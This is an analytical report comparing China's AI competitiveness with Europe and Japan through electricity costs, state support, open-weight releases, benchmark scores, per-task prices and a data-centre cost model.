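# China's AI competitiveness compared with Europe and Japan: electricity, chips, state policy and open-weight models

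## What is claimed about China's advantages, and what does an AI developer pay for?

Large language models are programs that answer written requests with text or code. American companies make the most capable ones. Chinese companies, among them DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu, offer models that are nearly as capable and much cheaper, and developers in the EU and Japan have to compete with both. Commentators usually attribute China's position to plentiful cheap electricity, government support and its companies' practice of publishing their models for anyone to download. Most of these commentators are comparing China with the United States. Developers in Europe and Japan pay different power prices and have different access to chips and capital, so an advantage that China has over American companies may be larger, smaller or absent in comparison with European and Japanese ones.

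### How developers make and sell a model

A developer starts with data, mostly text and code, and a model made of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training computes those numbers. Computers use the model to predict the next piece of a text, compare the prediction with the actual text, adjust the weights slightly, and repeat this across all the data. In later stages, people or other programs grade the model's answers, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some developers also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation.

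Inference means running a finished model. Every request requires new computation, so the cost of inference grows with use, while a developer pays for a training run once. Training and inference both need compute, meaning processing capacity in data centres. Developers quote prices per million tokens, where a token is a unit of text equal to roughly three quarters of an English word.

A model reaches customers in two main ways. Customers can pay to send requests through a connection called an API to a model on someone else's computers, or the developer can publish the model's weights. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) defines open-weight models as those whose numerical values are public for download. The training data usually stay private, but anyone with enough hardware can run and modify the model, and the developer may earn nothing from it.

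Where a model runs also determines which country's electricity its user pays for. A German firm that buys access to a model in a Chinese data centre pays indirectly for Chinese power, but it pays German electricity rates if it downloads the model and runs it in Frankfurt.

### What the money buys

A developer's spending falls under six heads:

- AI chips, the processors built for these calculations, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Huawei's Ascend line. A developer can also rent compute from a cloud company, and the rent then covers the next two items as well.
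- Buildings, with their cooling, networking and grid connection.
- Electricity, for the computing equipment and everything around it. Engineers express the overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), a data centre's total electricity use divided by what its computing equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.3, the site draws 1.3 kilowatt-hours for each one that reaches the computers.
- Staff, above all researchers and engineers.
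- Data, including licences, cleaning, and the people who write or grade sample answers.
- Failed experiments. Researchers try out designs that they later abandon, and this work takes up the same chips and power as the run that yields the product.

Chips and buildings last several years, so accountants spread the purchase price over their working life. That yearly figure plus running costs is the total cost of ownership, which depends a good deal on the assumed lifetime. The Tribune's *Jefferies favours China's AI strategy over US* (2025) reports that analysts at the investment bank Jefferies gave AI chips about three to four years, against 25 for fibre-optic cable. A $30,000 chip, for example, would cost $10,000 a year over three years or $7,500 over four, before running costs.

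For inference, the main items combine roughly as follows:

cost per million tokens = (hourly cost of chips and buildings + kilowatts used by the computers × PUE × price per kilowatt-hour) ÷ millions of tokens produced per hour

Cheap electricity lowers one term in the numerator, while better chips, busier chips and more efficient models all raise the denominator. Chinese developers have worked hard on making models more efficient. In *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, Prince Osaji (2026) lists three techniques that many of them use: "mixture of experts", which runs only the parameters that a given input needs; a method DeepSeek introduced for compressing what the model holds in memory; and predicting several tokens at once. None of these techniques depends on the price of electricity, and developers in Europe and Japan can use them too.

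The formula does not include what a developer spends on staff, data and failed experiments. The developer has to recover that money by charging more than its running costs. A company that only hosts someone else's open-weight model has no such spending to recover.

### The claim about cheap power

The phrase "electron gap" comes from OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, which used it in a September policy paper, *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025). The paper put China's new generating capacity in 2024 at 429 gigawatts (GW), equal to a third of all the capacity installed in the United States. In October, Christopher Lehane (2025), the company's chief global affairs officer, told the White House that the United States had added 51 GW and asked for a national target of 100 GW a year. OpenAI's public post *Seizing the AI opportunity* called electrons "the new oil". Jefferies reports a wider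 gap, 426 GW against 30 GW, because its American figure subtracts the capacity of plants that closed.

OpenAI was asking for faster permits and public finance for the kind of infrastructure it builds, which is a reason to read its framing with some care, though its figure for China is close to the one from Jefferies. The bigger difficulty is that these figures measure capacity rather than price. Capacity is what plants could deliver at full output, and wind and solar plants deliver much less on average. Adding capacity quickly may well shorten the wait for a grid connection, but it does not by itself show what a data centre pays per kilowatt-hour.

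Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds large data centres, also argues from quantity. In January 2026, he said on the podcast Moonshots that China would "far exceed the rest of the world" in AI computing power. According to investingLive's report of the interview, Musk saw electricity replacing chips as the main limit on growth, expected Chinese electricity output to reach about three times the American level in 2026, and thought China would solve its chip problem. Chinese output was 2.4 times the American level in 2025, according to figures in *China's electricity advantage in the AI race* (Yew and Wen, 2026). In July, Musk told *The Economist* that there was a "good chance" of China leading the world in AI. According to the summary in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Elon Musk* (2026), the obstacle was China's lower computing power, although Musk had predicted in January that China would lead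 in computing power.

Chris Wood, global head of equity research at Jefferies, told Fortune that China "basically has unlimited access to cheap energy", while the United States has a bottleneck (Gordon, 2026, *China could be the ‘big winner’ in the AI race*). But he expects the winners to be makers of cheap applications. He thinks model developers will end up like utilities, with heavy investment, interchangeable products and poor returns, so an investor who agrees with him might still avoid their shares.

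*US-China AI war boils down to a contest over electricity*, by the economist Andy Xie (2026), takes the argument furthest. Xie writes that models are multiplying and their performance is converging, so they will become a commodity like steel or aluminium. Sellers of a commodity compete on cost, and since electricity is the largest cost of AI services, the price of tokens will follow the price of power. Xie puts the lifetime cost of Chinese solar power at about two US cents per kilowatt-hour, but notes that transmission from the western deserts to the industrial east can easily double it, and so argues that data centres should go west. Both premises are open to challenge. Models may stay different enough for buyers to pay more for a better one, and Henry He, chief financial officer of the Chinese search company Baidu, told the Jefferies forum that Gordon covered that power can make up about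 35% of inference costs, which leaves 65% for other things. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has predicted that the cost of AI "will converge to the cost of energy", whereas Xie writes as if it already has.

Lehane, Wood and Xie all compare China with the United States. So does Li (2026), who called electricity "Washington's shortest stave" in *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals*, published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Musk's "rest of the world" includes Europe and Japan only by implication. Jeffrey Wu (2025), an investor at MindWorks Capital, contrasts China with "the United States and its allies" in *Electricity will decide the AI race*. This comparison is broader, but it groups countries with very different power systems.

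Slashdot's *Europe Must Invest in Open Source AI or Cede To China* reports that Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, said at Davos in January 2026 that Europe must pay for its own open models and deal with its energy prices, or it would end up depending on Chinese models. The French developer Mistral AI, by contrast, regards cheap nuclear power as a French advantage and wants it kept for European firms, according to Stan (2026) in *France’s energy advantage is its AI edge, if it keeps it*. Chang (2026), in *Mistral AI urges France to reserve cheap power for European AI firms*, reports that the company worries American companies will buy the power and sell it back as expensive AI services. Mistral would gain from such a rule, but a single "European electricity price" is still clearly the wrong thing to compare with China's.

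### The claim about state backing

In a submission to the White House on 13 March 2025, Lehane (2025) called DeepSeek "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available" and said China could quickly marshal data, energy, talent and money. The chairmen of two US House committees made a more detailed accusation on 20 November 2026, in a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. They wrote that leading Chinese developers are losing large sums of money while charging prices that American developers struggle to match, and that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute keep the Chinese companies in business.

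In Osaji's account, the Chinese state mostly plans, and private companies supply the efficient designs. The central government has taken control of where data centres go, after local governments raced to build them without regard to demand or power supply. It is linking existing centres into a national network so that companies can use idle capacity, and since 2022 it has steered heavy computing to western provinces where energy is easier to get.

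"State backing" covers at least four things in these accounts and the wider debate: public money, ownership or voting rights, regulation and direction, and technical work by state bodies. A developer might have one without the others, and state direction can cost a company money as well as save it. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, told the Financial Times in November 2025 that "China is going to win the AI race". Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025) reports that one of his reasons was that Beijing subsidised energy to get companies to run Chinese chips. Gizmodo's *Nvidia CEO Says China Will Win the Global AI Race* also quotes Huang as saying "power is free" and cites a report that subsidies had cut some data centres' energy bills by up to half. Because these subsidies are both state backing and cheap power, the first claim, they should be counted only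 once among China's advantages. Huang, who wants to sell chips in China, softened his prediction the same day, saying China was "nanoseconds behind America".

### The claim about open weights

The claimed advantage of China's open models is that they spread widely. In October 2025 Jefferies expected them to set off an "inference boom", as entrepreneurs built cheap, specific products on top of them. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that China turned to getting cheap models that are nearly as good as the best into wide use because American export controls, which limit the chips China can buy, had left its companies short of compute. The House chairmen regard open release as a deliberate state strategy to make other countries dependent, and cite a State Council instruction to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence".

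Osaji points out that a model anyone can download is harder to make money from, so its developer needs to keep the initial expense low. On that reasoning, low development costs make it affordable to release open weights, but releasing them does not reduce the developer's own costs.

### Ability, price and adoption

People who call Chinese AI "competitive" can mean three different things.

Ability is how well a model performs tasks, which researchers measure with standard tests. Huang's "nanoseconds behind" is a statement about ability.

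Osaji reports that users pay about $1.71 per million tokens for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and $11.25 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, though newer models have since overtaken both. Osaji reads the gap as evidence that Chinese models are cheap to run, while the House chairmen read low prices as a sign of losses that the state helps to cover. Prices alone don't show which reading is right, because a company may sell below cost. A lower price per token also doesn't always make a job cheaper, since one model may need many more tokens than another.

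Adoption is how many people use a model and for how much of their work. Jeffrey Wu (2026), in *Are the US’ AI models better than China’s?*, argues that it may not matter that American models are more capable if Chinese models are cheap enough and good enough for mass use. Adoption is usually measured by downloads, but downloading a model is free and shows little about later use. Osaji cites an industry estimate that up to 80% of developers who work with open-weight tools build on Chinese models, which excludes developers who use only paid, closed models.

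Profit is a separate matter again. A company can do well on all three counts and lose money.

### The links in each argument

Each claim is a chain of steps, and a failure at any step weakens the conclusion.

| Claim | First link | Second link | Third link | Fourth link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap power | Data centres in China pay less for electricity than those in the EU and Japan, or get it sooner | Electricity is a large enough part of the cost of compute for the difference to matter | Developers can obtain the chips to turn power into compute | They pass the saving on in lower prices or spend it on better models |
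| State backing | Public money, ownership, direction or technical work reaches model developers | It exceeds what European and Japanese governments provide | It lowers a cost that developers bear, or improves their models | The gain outweighs waste and the burden of state control |
| Open weights | Companies and programmers abroad choose Chinese models | They keep using them in real products | That use brings the developer revenue, improvements or influence | The return exceeds the sales that the developer gives up |

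As a rough estimate, if electricity makes up 35% of total cost, Baidu's figure, a Chinese developer that pays half as much for electricity as a rival with otherwise identical costs would have a total cost 17.5% lower. In the March 2025 submission, Lehane estimated that the cost of using a given level of AI capability falls about tenfold every year. At that rate, it falls by 17.5% in about one month. Lehane also wrote that a model's intelligence rises roughly with the logarithm of the resources behind it. If the same saving applied to training, the developer could buy 21% more compute for the same money, which on Lehane's relationship would bring about a twelfth of the improvement expected from ten times the compute.

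This calculation doesn't apply to Musk's version of the argument, which is about how much compute a country can build. If power is the limit, a country with far more of it could pull far ahead, whatever the price. Whether it does then depends on the third link, the chips.

One of the three claims can also be true without the others. *造，还是投降？* ("Build, or surrender?"), an essay on Mistral's future published by the Chinese business site Huxiu in November 2026, describes a Mistral customer that switched to Alibaba's Qwen, Zhipu's GLM and Moonshot's Kimi. The customer ran them on servers in Europe and halved its costs. The essay does not name the customer, so the figure is hard to check. But if the account is right, Chinese developers beat a European one on price and adoption while their models ran on European electricity.

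## How do Chinese models compare with European and Japanese ones in ability and price?

The best Chinese models score well above the best EU model and well below the best American ones on the Intelligence Index, a ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis. No Japanese developer has a score. The French company Mistral charges about as little per token as most of its Chinese rivals, but some Chinese models do the same work at a fraction of the cost of Mistral's.

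### How the index is built

Artificial Analysis (2026) released the fifth version of the index on 27 October 2026. A model's score is a weighted average of nine tests in four groups, each worth a quarter:

- Knowledge work: completing office assignments, operating business software, and answering questions about long PDF documents.
- Coding: changing real open-source projects, and doing jobs through a terminal, a text-only way of controlling a computer.
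- Science: carrying out research workflows and solving research-level physics problems.
- General: 3,000 factual questions, with part of the marks for not inventing answers, and 1,000 very hard exam questions.

In the open-source coding test, attempts are marked on whether the project's maintainer would accept the change, and an attempt that fails any essential check scores zero. Tests with private questions or answers make up 60% of the index, which matters because developers can train models on published questions, deliberately or by accident.

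Some of the tests are small. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists 40 physics problems, worth 10% of the index, so solving one more adds a quarter of a point. A few such differences add up to a point or two, so a gap of that size is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

Scores from different versions can't be compared either. GLM-5.3, from Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), scored 60 in August but scores 32 on the fifth version because the tests became harder.

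### Where each group stands

These are the latest scores on the fifth version, from October to December 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives the American leader's score, and its *MiniMax-M4* gives the newest Chinese score.

| Model | Developer | Score | Points behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic (US) | 65 | 0 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI (US) | 62 | 3 |
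| MiniMax-M4 | MiniMax (China) | 47 | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) | 46 | 19 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | Alibaba (China) | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek (China) | 33 | 32 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai (China) | 32 | 33 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral AI (France) | 26 | 39 |

MiniMax and Moonshot are far ahead of the other three Chinese developers, which are effectively tied. MiniMax's M4 is the highest-scoring Chinese model, but European and Japanese companies cannot download it because MiniMax has not published its weights. The best Chinese model they can download is Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

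Mistral is the only EU developer among the 83 entries with scores on Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* at the end of October. Its best model is 20 points behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, but only six to eight behind Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba. When Mistral launched a preview of Large 4 on 6 October, it called the model "competitive with the strongest open-source models globally" and said that it significantly outperformed any open-weight model from the US or Europe. The first claim is somewhat exaggerated. *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) reported that Large 4 was the best model from outside the US and China on the previous version of Artificial Analysis' index, but behind open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. The second claim was out of date by November, when Artificial Analysis listed an open-weight model from the American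 company Thinking Machines with a score of 31.

Size doesn't explain Mistral's position, because its Large 4 has about 1.1 trillion parameters, more than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (552 billion) or GLM-5.3 (753 billion). Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B scores 20 with about a fortieth of Large 4's parameters.

How far Chinese models trail American ones depends on what is being tested. On the fourth version of the index, the best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader. On the fifth, it was 12 points behind on the day of release, and Claude Fable 5.2 has since widened the gap. The gap was widest on the hard exam questions, where Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37% and the leader 68%, and on the science workflows, where they scored 34% and 63%. Artificial Analysis does not class either test as private, which is evidence against the idea that the gap grew because Chinese developers had tuned their models to published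 questions, which the new version relies on less. On one of the two coding tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro beat every American model with 67%. It seems weaker in science and hard exam questions than in routine technical work.

In Green European Journal's *Beyond the Race*, Marielle Düh cites estimates that the best Chinese models are three to six months behind the American ones. Index points don't convert into months, so both measures can be right.

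### Japanese and European languages

The Japanese developers most often named as competitors are Preferred Networks, SoftBank, Sakana AI and the telecoms company NTT, which makes the tsuzumi models. None of them has a score on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, so it cannot be used to compare them with the American or Chinese leaders. Artificial Analysis has scored only some of the models it lists, so a missing score does not imply that a model would score poorly.

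The index is in any case a poor test of what these companies sell, because it is mainly in English. Artificial Analysis measures performance in other languages separately and does not count it towards the score. A model trained on more Japanese text, with its answers graded by Japanese speakers, could plausibly write a better letter to a Japanese customer than its English scores suggest. The same could be true of Mistral's models in French or German. The index cannot be used to check this, because it contains no like-for-like comparison in any of these languages.

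The separate measurements include Global-MMLU-Lite, a set of general-knowledge questions in many languages. It can show whether a model answers less accurately when the question is in Japanese. It is a weaker guide to how well a model does office work, such as drafting a contract under Japanese law. A fair comparison would test Chinese, European and Japanese models at the same time, on tasks written by native speakers and with the answers kept private.

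The cost of using a model also depends on the language. Each developer's software splits text into tokens differently, and one designed mainly for English and Chinese may need more tokens for a page of Japanese. Two models with the same price per token can therefore cost different amounts for the same Japanese document.

### Prices per token

Developers charge separately for input, the text a customer sends, and output, the text the model produces. They give a large discount on cached input, which is text they have recently processed and kept in memory. Artificial Analysis combines the three prices into a blended price, assuming seven parts cached input, two parts fresh input and one part output.

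| Model | Input, $ per million tokens | Output, $ per million tokens | Blended, $ per million tokens | Cost per index task, $ | Date of prices (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 40.00 | 5.70 | 26.54 | November |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.00 | 10.00 | – | 1.27 | November |
| MiniMax-M4 | 0.80 | 3.10 | 0.50 | 1.74 | December |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | – | – | 1.54 | 3.68 | November |
| GLM-5.3 | – | – | 0.90 | 5.01 | November |
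| Qwen3.8 27B | – | – | 0.47 | 3.53 | November |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.18 | 0.60 | October |
| Mistral Large 4 | 0.68 | 2.09 | 0.40 | 2.06 | October |

The blended prices of Claude Fable 5.2 and MiniMax-M4 are calculated from their list prices and cache discounts. Mistral's input and output prices come from ModelIndex.ai's *Mistral Large 4 API Pricing & Speed* (2026), which recorded them during the preview. They still match the blended price that Artificial Analysis listed in November.

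Of the Chinese models in the table, only DeepSeek's has a lower blended price than Mistral's. The DeepSeek rates in the table apply at peak hours, and customers pay half as much at other times, according to Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*.

Chinese prices have also risen as the models have improved. At the end of July, Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 (max)* listed the model's output price as $0.28, less than a quarter of its successor's peak rate. In July, Moonshot raised its output price from $4 for Kimi K2.6 to $15 for Kimi K3, though K3.1 Pro is about a third cheaper than K3 on the blended measure, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi*.

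### Why cost per task is the better measure

Cost per task reflects how many tokens a model uses. For each test, Artificial Analysis adds up the cost of all the tokens at the developer's prices and divides by the number of tasks. It then averages the results across the nine tests, using the same weights as for the scores.

MiniMax-M4 costs more per task than OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol despite its lower token prices. Its fresh input costs 40% as much and its output 31% as much. GPT-6.1 Sol costs $1.27 per task, so with the same token use at these rates, MiniMax-M4 would cost at most $0.51. It actually costs $1.74, 37% more than GPT-6.1 Sol, probably because it uses more tokens or because less of its input qualifies for the cache discount. It also scores lower, at 47 compared with 55.

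Most of these tokens are input. Over the whole index, MiniMax-M4 produced 143 million output tokens, twice the median for comparable models. It took in 13.9 billion input tokens, almost a hundred times as many, which is normal when a model works as an agent and rereads the same files and instructions at every step. At list prices, the output would cost about $440. The input would cost about $11,100 at the full rate or $670 at the cached rate, so the total depends heavily on caching.

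Cost per task is an average over all tasks, including failed ones, so a model that gives up quickly looks cheap. It also depends on the effort setting, which controls how long a model works on a problem. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at $0.98 per task on low effort and 58 at $10.04 on the highest setting.

The results also depend on the version of the index. Z.ai told investors in its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) that its GLM models had nearly doubled their index score in about 11 months while their cost per task stayed at around $0.20, and that the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash cost $0.045. It took both costs from Artificial Analysis as of 27 August. On the fifth version of the index, GLM-5.3 costs $5.01 per task and GLM-5.3-Flash $0.58, about 25 and 13 times as much, probably because the newer tests require far more tokens. A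 buyer with long agent-style jobs should expect costs closer to those on the fifth version, and the $0.20 figure can't be compared with a rival's cost on that version.

On the fifth version, Chinese developers have no general cost advantage over Mistral. Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8 Max score higher than Mistral Large 4 but cost more per task, with Qwen3.8 Max at $10.02. MiniMax-M4 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash score higher and cost less, so there is little reason to prefer Mistral's model on score and cost alone.

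Some American models match Chinese ones at a much lower cost per task, which weakens the common view that Chinese models are nearly as good and much cheaper. GPT-6.1 Sol on medium effort scores 46, the same as Kimi K3.1 Pro, and costs $0.36 per task, a tenth as much. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) found that in mid-November, only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had models that no other model outscored at the same or a lower cost per task. A company in Germany or Japan that wants the most ability for its money, and doesn't mind depending on an American supplier, would do better with one of those models.

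### What the "100x" claim compares

The largest figure in circulation comes from the headline of Diadko's *China's up to 100x cost advantage is reshaping the AI race* (July 2026). This is an upper limit, because the ratio depends almost entirely on which two models are compared.

That month, Artificial Analysis (2026) put the cost per task at $0.04 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and $1.80, or 45 times as much, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. But Moonshot's Kimi K3, also a Chinese model, cost $0.94, only about 10% less than the $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

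The newer figures can produce a "100x" price gap, but most of it is the difference between a top model and a modest one, whatever country they come from. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $26.54 per task, 102 times as much as Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro at $0.26, but it scores 65 and MiMo scores 30. The gap is even larger between two American models. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra on low effort scores 29 and costs $0.07 per task, so Claude Fable 5.2 costs almost 380 times as much.

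The fairest way to compare Chinese and European models on price is to choose models of similar ability. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Flash scores 27 at $0.13 per task, while Mistral Large 4 scores 26 at $2.06, so the European model costs about 16 times as much. List prices per token would not have revealed the size of this gap. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, an American model, is nearly as cheap as Xiaomi's, scoring 28 at $0.15 per task.

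## How much of the cost of AI computing is electricity?

Electricity makes up about 7% of the yearly cost of a large new AI data centre in the United States, according to a cost model from the research group Epoch AI. Most of the rest pays for chips. If a data centre in China differed from one in the EU and one in Japan only in the price it paid for electricity, it would cost about 3% less per year than the European one and 3% to 8% less than the Japanese one. The range for Japan is wide because sources give different electricity prices.

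### The data centre in the model

Epoch AI's hypothetical site has 1 gigawatt (GW) of computing equipment, belongs to a large American cloud company and draws all its power from the grid. Its servers are Nvidia GB200 NVL72 systems, cabinets that hold 72 GPUs each. The site costs $8.5 billion a year, or $8.5 million per megawatt (MW). This covers servers, networking, the building, substations, cables, land, electricity, water, maintenance, technicians and taxes. It leaves out the researchers and data that a model developer also pays for, so electricity is an even smaller share of a developer's whole budget.

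Three inputs determine how much the site spends on electricity:

- The price is 8.34 US cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh). This is an average of industrial prices in American states in 2024, with more weight for states that have more data centre projects.
- PUE is 1.14, so cooling and other overheads add 14% to what the computing equipment uses.
- Utilisation is 71%. This refers to power: on average, the equipment draws 71% of its maximum. It doesn't show how much useful computing the chips do.

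### How the price of a chip becomes a yearly cost

Dividing the price of a chip by its years of life ignores the cost of the money tied up in it, on which lenders and shareholders expect a return. Epoch AI therefore multiplies the purchase price by a capital recovery factor, which works like the fixed yearly payment on a loan:

factor = r × (1 + r)ⁿ ÷ ((1 + r)ⁿ − 1)

Here n is the life of the equipment in years and r is the yearly cost of capital. Epoch AI uses a factor of 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for buildings, which last longer. At 0.24, a $30,000 chip costs $7,200 a year. A life of five and a half years and a 9% cost of capital, for example, would give this factor. Spreading the $30,000 evenly over five and a half years gives only about $5,450 a year, so the return on capital is roughly a quarter of the yearly cost in this example.

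For other equipment lives, Epoch AI puts the site's total at about $13 billion a year if servers and networking last three years, and $7 billion if they last seven. An equipment purchase price of about $26 billion and a 9% cost of capital reproduce both totals to the nearest billion. On that estimate, servers and networking cost $6.2 billion a year, nearly three quarters of the total. The estimate is rough but plausible, since adding $10 billion for the building gives $36 billion, which is within the range of $30 billion to $44 billion implied by the brokerage Bernstein's figures in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*.

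### The electricity bill

The yearly bill follows from one multiplication:

yearly power cost = capacity × PUE × utilisation × 8,760 hours × price

Epoch AI's site uses about 7.1 billion kWh a year (1,000,000 kilowatts × 1.14 × 0.71 × 8,760 hours). At 8.34 cents per kWh, that costs about $590 million, or 7% of the $8.5 billion total. Each additional cent per kWh adds $71 million, or 0.8% of the total.

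Other estimates are similar once differences in electricity prices are taken into account. Bernstein's analysts put the annual electricity bill for a gigawatt of data center capacity at $1.3 billion, a higher figure because they assumed a price of 15 cents per kWh. Their estimate implies 8.7 billion kWh, close to what a gigawatt uses when it runs at full power all year. At Epoch AI's price, that electricity would cost about $720 million.

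ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* compares two 400 MW sites over three years. Electricity costs about $350 million in China, at 6 cents per kWh, and just under $600 million in the US, at 9 cents. That is about 5% of total spending at the Chinese site, if it uses Huawei's systems, and about 6% at the US site. ChinaTalk considers electricity costs negligible compared with construction and hardware. Electricity's share would be somewhat higher at a site that stayed open longer, because the comparison counts the full cost of the building in the first three years.

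A PUE of 1.14 is lower than the 1.4 in Epoch AI's separate analysis of where the power goes in such a site, which describes a data centre at peak operation. At that point, GPUs take only about 41% of the power, and the rest goes to other computing equipment, cooling and losses. The electricity bill depends on average power use over the year rather than the peak, which determines the size of the grid connection. Even with a PUE of 1.4 all year, electricity would cost about $730 million, or 8.4% of the total.

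### China, the EU and Japan in the same model

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated that energy-intensive industries paid an average of 7.7 cents per kWh in China and 11.5 cents in the EU in 2024, as the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported. The IEA found that EU prices were again about 50% higher than Chinese prices in 2025. A data centre's tariff can be higher or lower than these industrial averages.

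For Japan, Intratec's *Track Electricity Prices* puts the industrial price at 17.5 yen per kilowatt-hour in April 2026, while GlobalPetrolPrices' *Japan electricity prices* puts the business price, including all taxes and fees, at 28.98 yen in March 2025. GlobalPetrolPrices converts its figure to 18.5 cents, and at the same exchange rate Intratec's is 11.2 cents. The two may well cover different customers and taxes. Hokkaido Electric's regional charges, which the gas supplier Air Liquide (2026) uses in its price index, fall between the two, averaging 25.09 yen, or 16 cents, in the first half of 2026.

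Electricity is much cheaper in parts of northern and western China than the Chinese average. Chen's *Ulanqab Turns Into China's Top AI Data Center Hub* reports prices of 0.32 to 0.35 yuan (about 5 cents) per kilowatt-hour in the Inner Mongolian city of Ulanqab. City News Service's *China taps northwestern energy hub to power AI demand in Shanghai* gives a similar figure for Karamay, in the far west.

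The table puts each price into Epoch AI's model and leaves everything else unchanged.

| Price used | US cents per kWh | Electricity, $ million a year | Total, $ billion a year | Electricity's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low price, northern and western China | 5.0 | 355 | 8.26 | 4.3% |
| China, industrial average | 7.7 | 546 | 8.45 | 6.5% |
| United States, Epoch AI's price | 8.34 | 591 | 8.50 | 7.0% |
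| Japan, lower figure | 11.2 | 794 | 8.70 | 9.1% |
| EU, industrial average | 11.5 | 815 | 8.72 | 9.3% |
| Japan, Hokkaido tariff | 16.0 | 1,134 | 9.04 | 12.5% |
| Japan, higher figure | 18.5 | 1,312 | 9.22 | 14.2% |

At average prices, the Chinese site spends about $270 million a year less on electricity than the EU one, or 3% of the total. Compared with the Japanese site, it saves about $250 million at the lower Japanese price and $770 million at the higher one, or 3% and 8% of the Japanese total. If the Chinese site pays 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, it saves about 5% against the EU and 5% to 10% against Japan. This somewhat overstates China's advantage, because it compares some of the cheapest places in China with averages elsewhere.

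Wholesale power in Japan costs about as much as delivered power in China, before grid charges and levies are added. The Japanese economy ministry's *Monitoring report of voluntary efforts and competitive status* (2025) gives an average day-ahead price of 12.29 yen, or 7.8 cents, per kilowatt-hour in the year to March 2025. The lower Japanese retail price may understate what many data centres pay, but better data would probably not eliminate Japan's disadvantage.

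The gap has probably widened since the period those averages cover. IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026) reports that wholesale prices in the EU and Japan were more than 30% higher in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, after the Strait of Hormuz crisis pushed up gas prices. The EU wholesale average in 2025 was 9.5 cents, so a 30% rise would add almost 3 cents. If EU data centres paid the whole increase for a year and Chinese prices stayed the same, China's saving would grow from 3% of the total cost to about 5%.

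### What the comparison holds equal

Epoch AI's estimate is for an American site, with American construction costs, taxes and financing. Replacing the electricity price with a Chinese or European one shows the effect of that price alone, but it doesn't give the real cost of a data centre in either place. Export controls also prevent many Chinese developers from buying GB200 systems freely.

Construction may contribute more to China's cost advantage than electricity does. ChinaTalk assumes that a data centre building costs $6 million per MW in China and $10 million in the US. For a gigawatt, the difference is $4 billion, or $520 million a year using Epoch AI's annualisation factor of 0.13. That is nearly twice the saving on electricity between China and the EU. If construction costs in Europe and Japan are close to those in the US, China's overall cost advantage in running a data centre, before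 counting the price of chips, is considerably larger than its advantage in electricity. Technicians' wages are also lower in China, but data centres employ so few technicians that this makes little difference.

### Different chips and dearer capital

The 3% gap between China and the EU depends on how much everything besides electricity costs. When equipment costs less per kilowatt, electricity makes up a larger share of the total. The next table changes one assumption at a time. The totals for three and seven years are Epoch AI's, and the other rows use the estimates of $26 billion for equipment and $10 billion for the building.

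| Assumption | Total at 8.34 cents, $ billion a year | Electricity's share | China's saving against the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8.5 | 7% | 3.1% |
| Equipment lasts 3 years | 13 | 5% | 2.0% |
| Equipment lasts 7 years | 7 | 8% | 3.7% |
| Capital costs 12% a year instead of 9% | 9.3 | 6% | 2.8% |
| Equipment costs 26% less per kilowatt | 6.9 | 9% | 3.8% |
| Equipment costs half as much per kilowatt | 5.4 | 11% | 4.8% |
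| Equipment already paid for | 2.3 | 26% | 11% |

Raising the cost of capital by three percentage points adds about $750 million a year, or about $250 million per point. That is almost as much as the extra cost of paying average EU electricity prices instead of Chinese ones. A European company whose cost of capital was one point lower than a Chinese rival's would therefore offset most of the rival's advantage in electricity costs. If its cost of capital were higher than the rival's, it would fall further behind.

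Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 corresponds to the row where equipment costs 26% less. ChinaTalk puts its price at $8 million for about 600 kilowatts, or $13,300 per kilowatt, compared with $17,900 for Nvidia's GB200 system. At the lower price, electricity rises to 9% of the total cost. That figure does not account for differences in how much computing each system does per kilowatt-hour.

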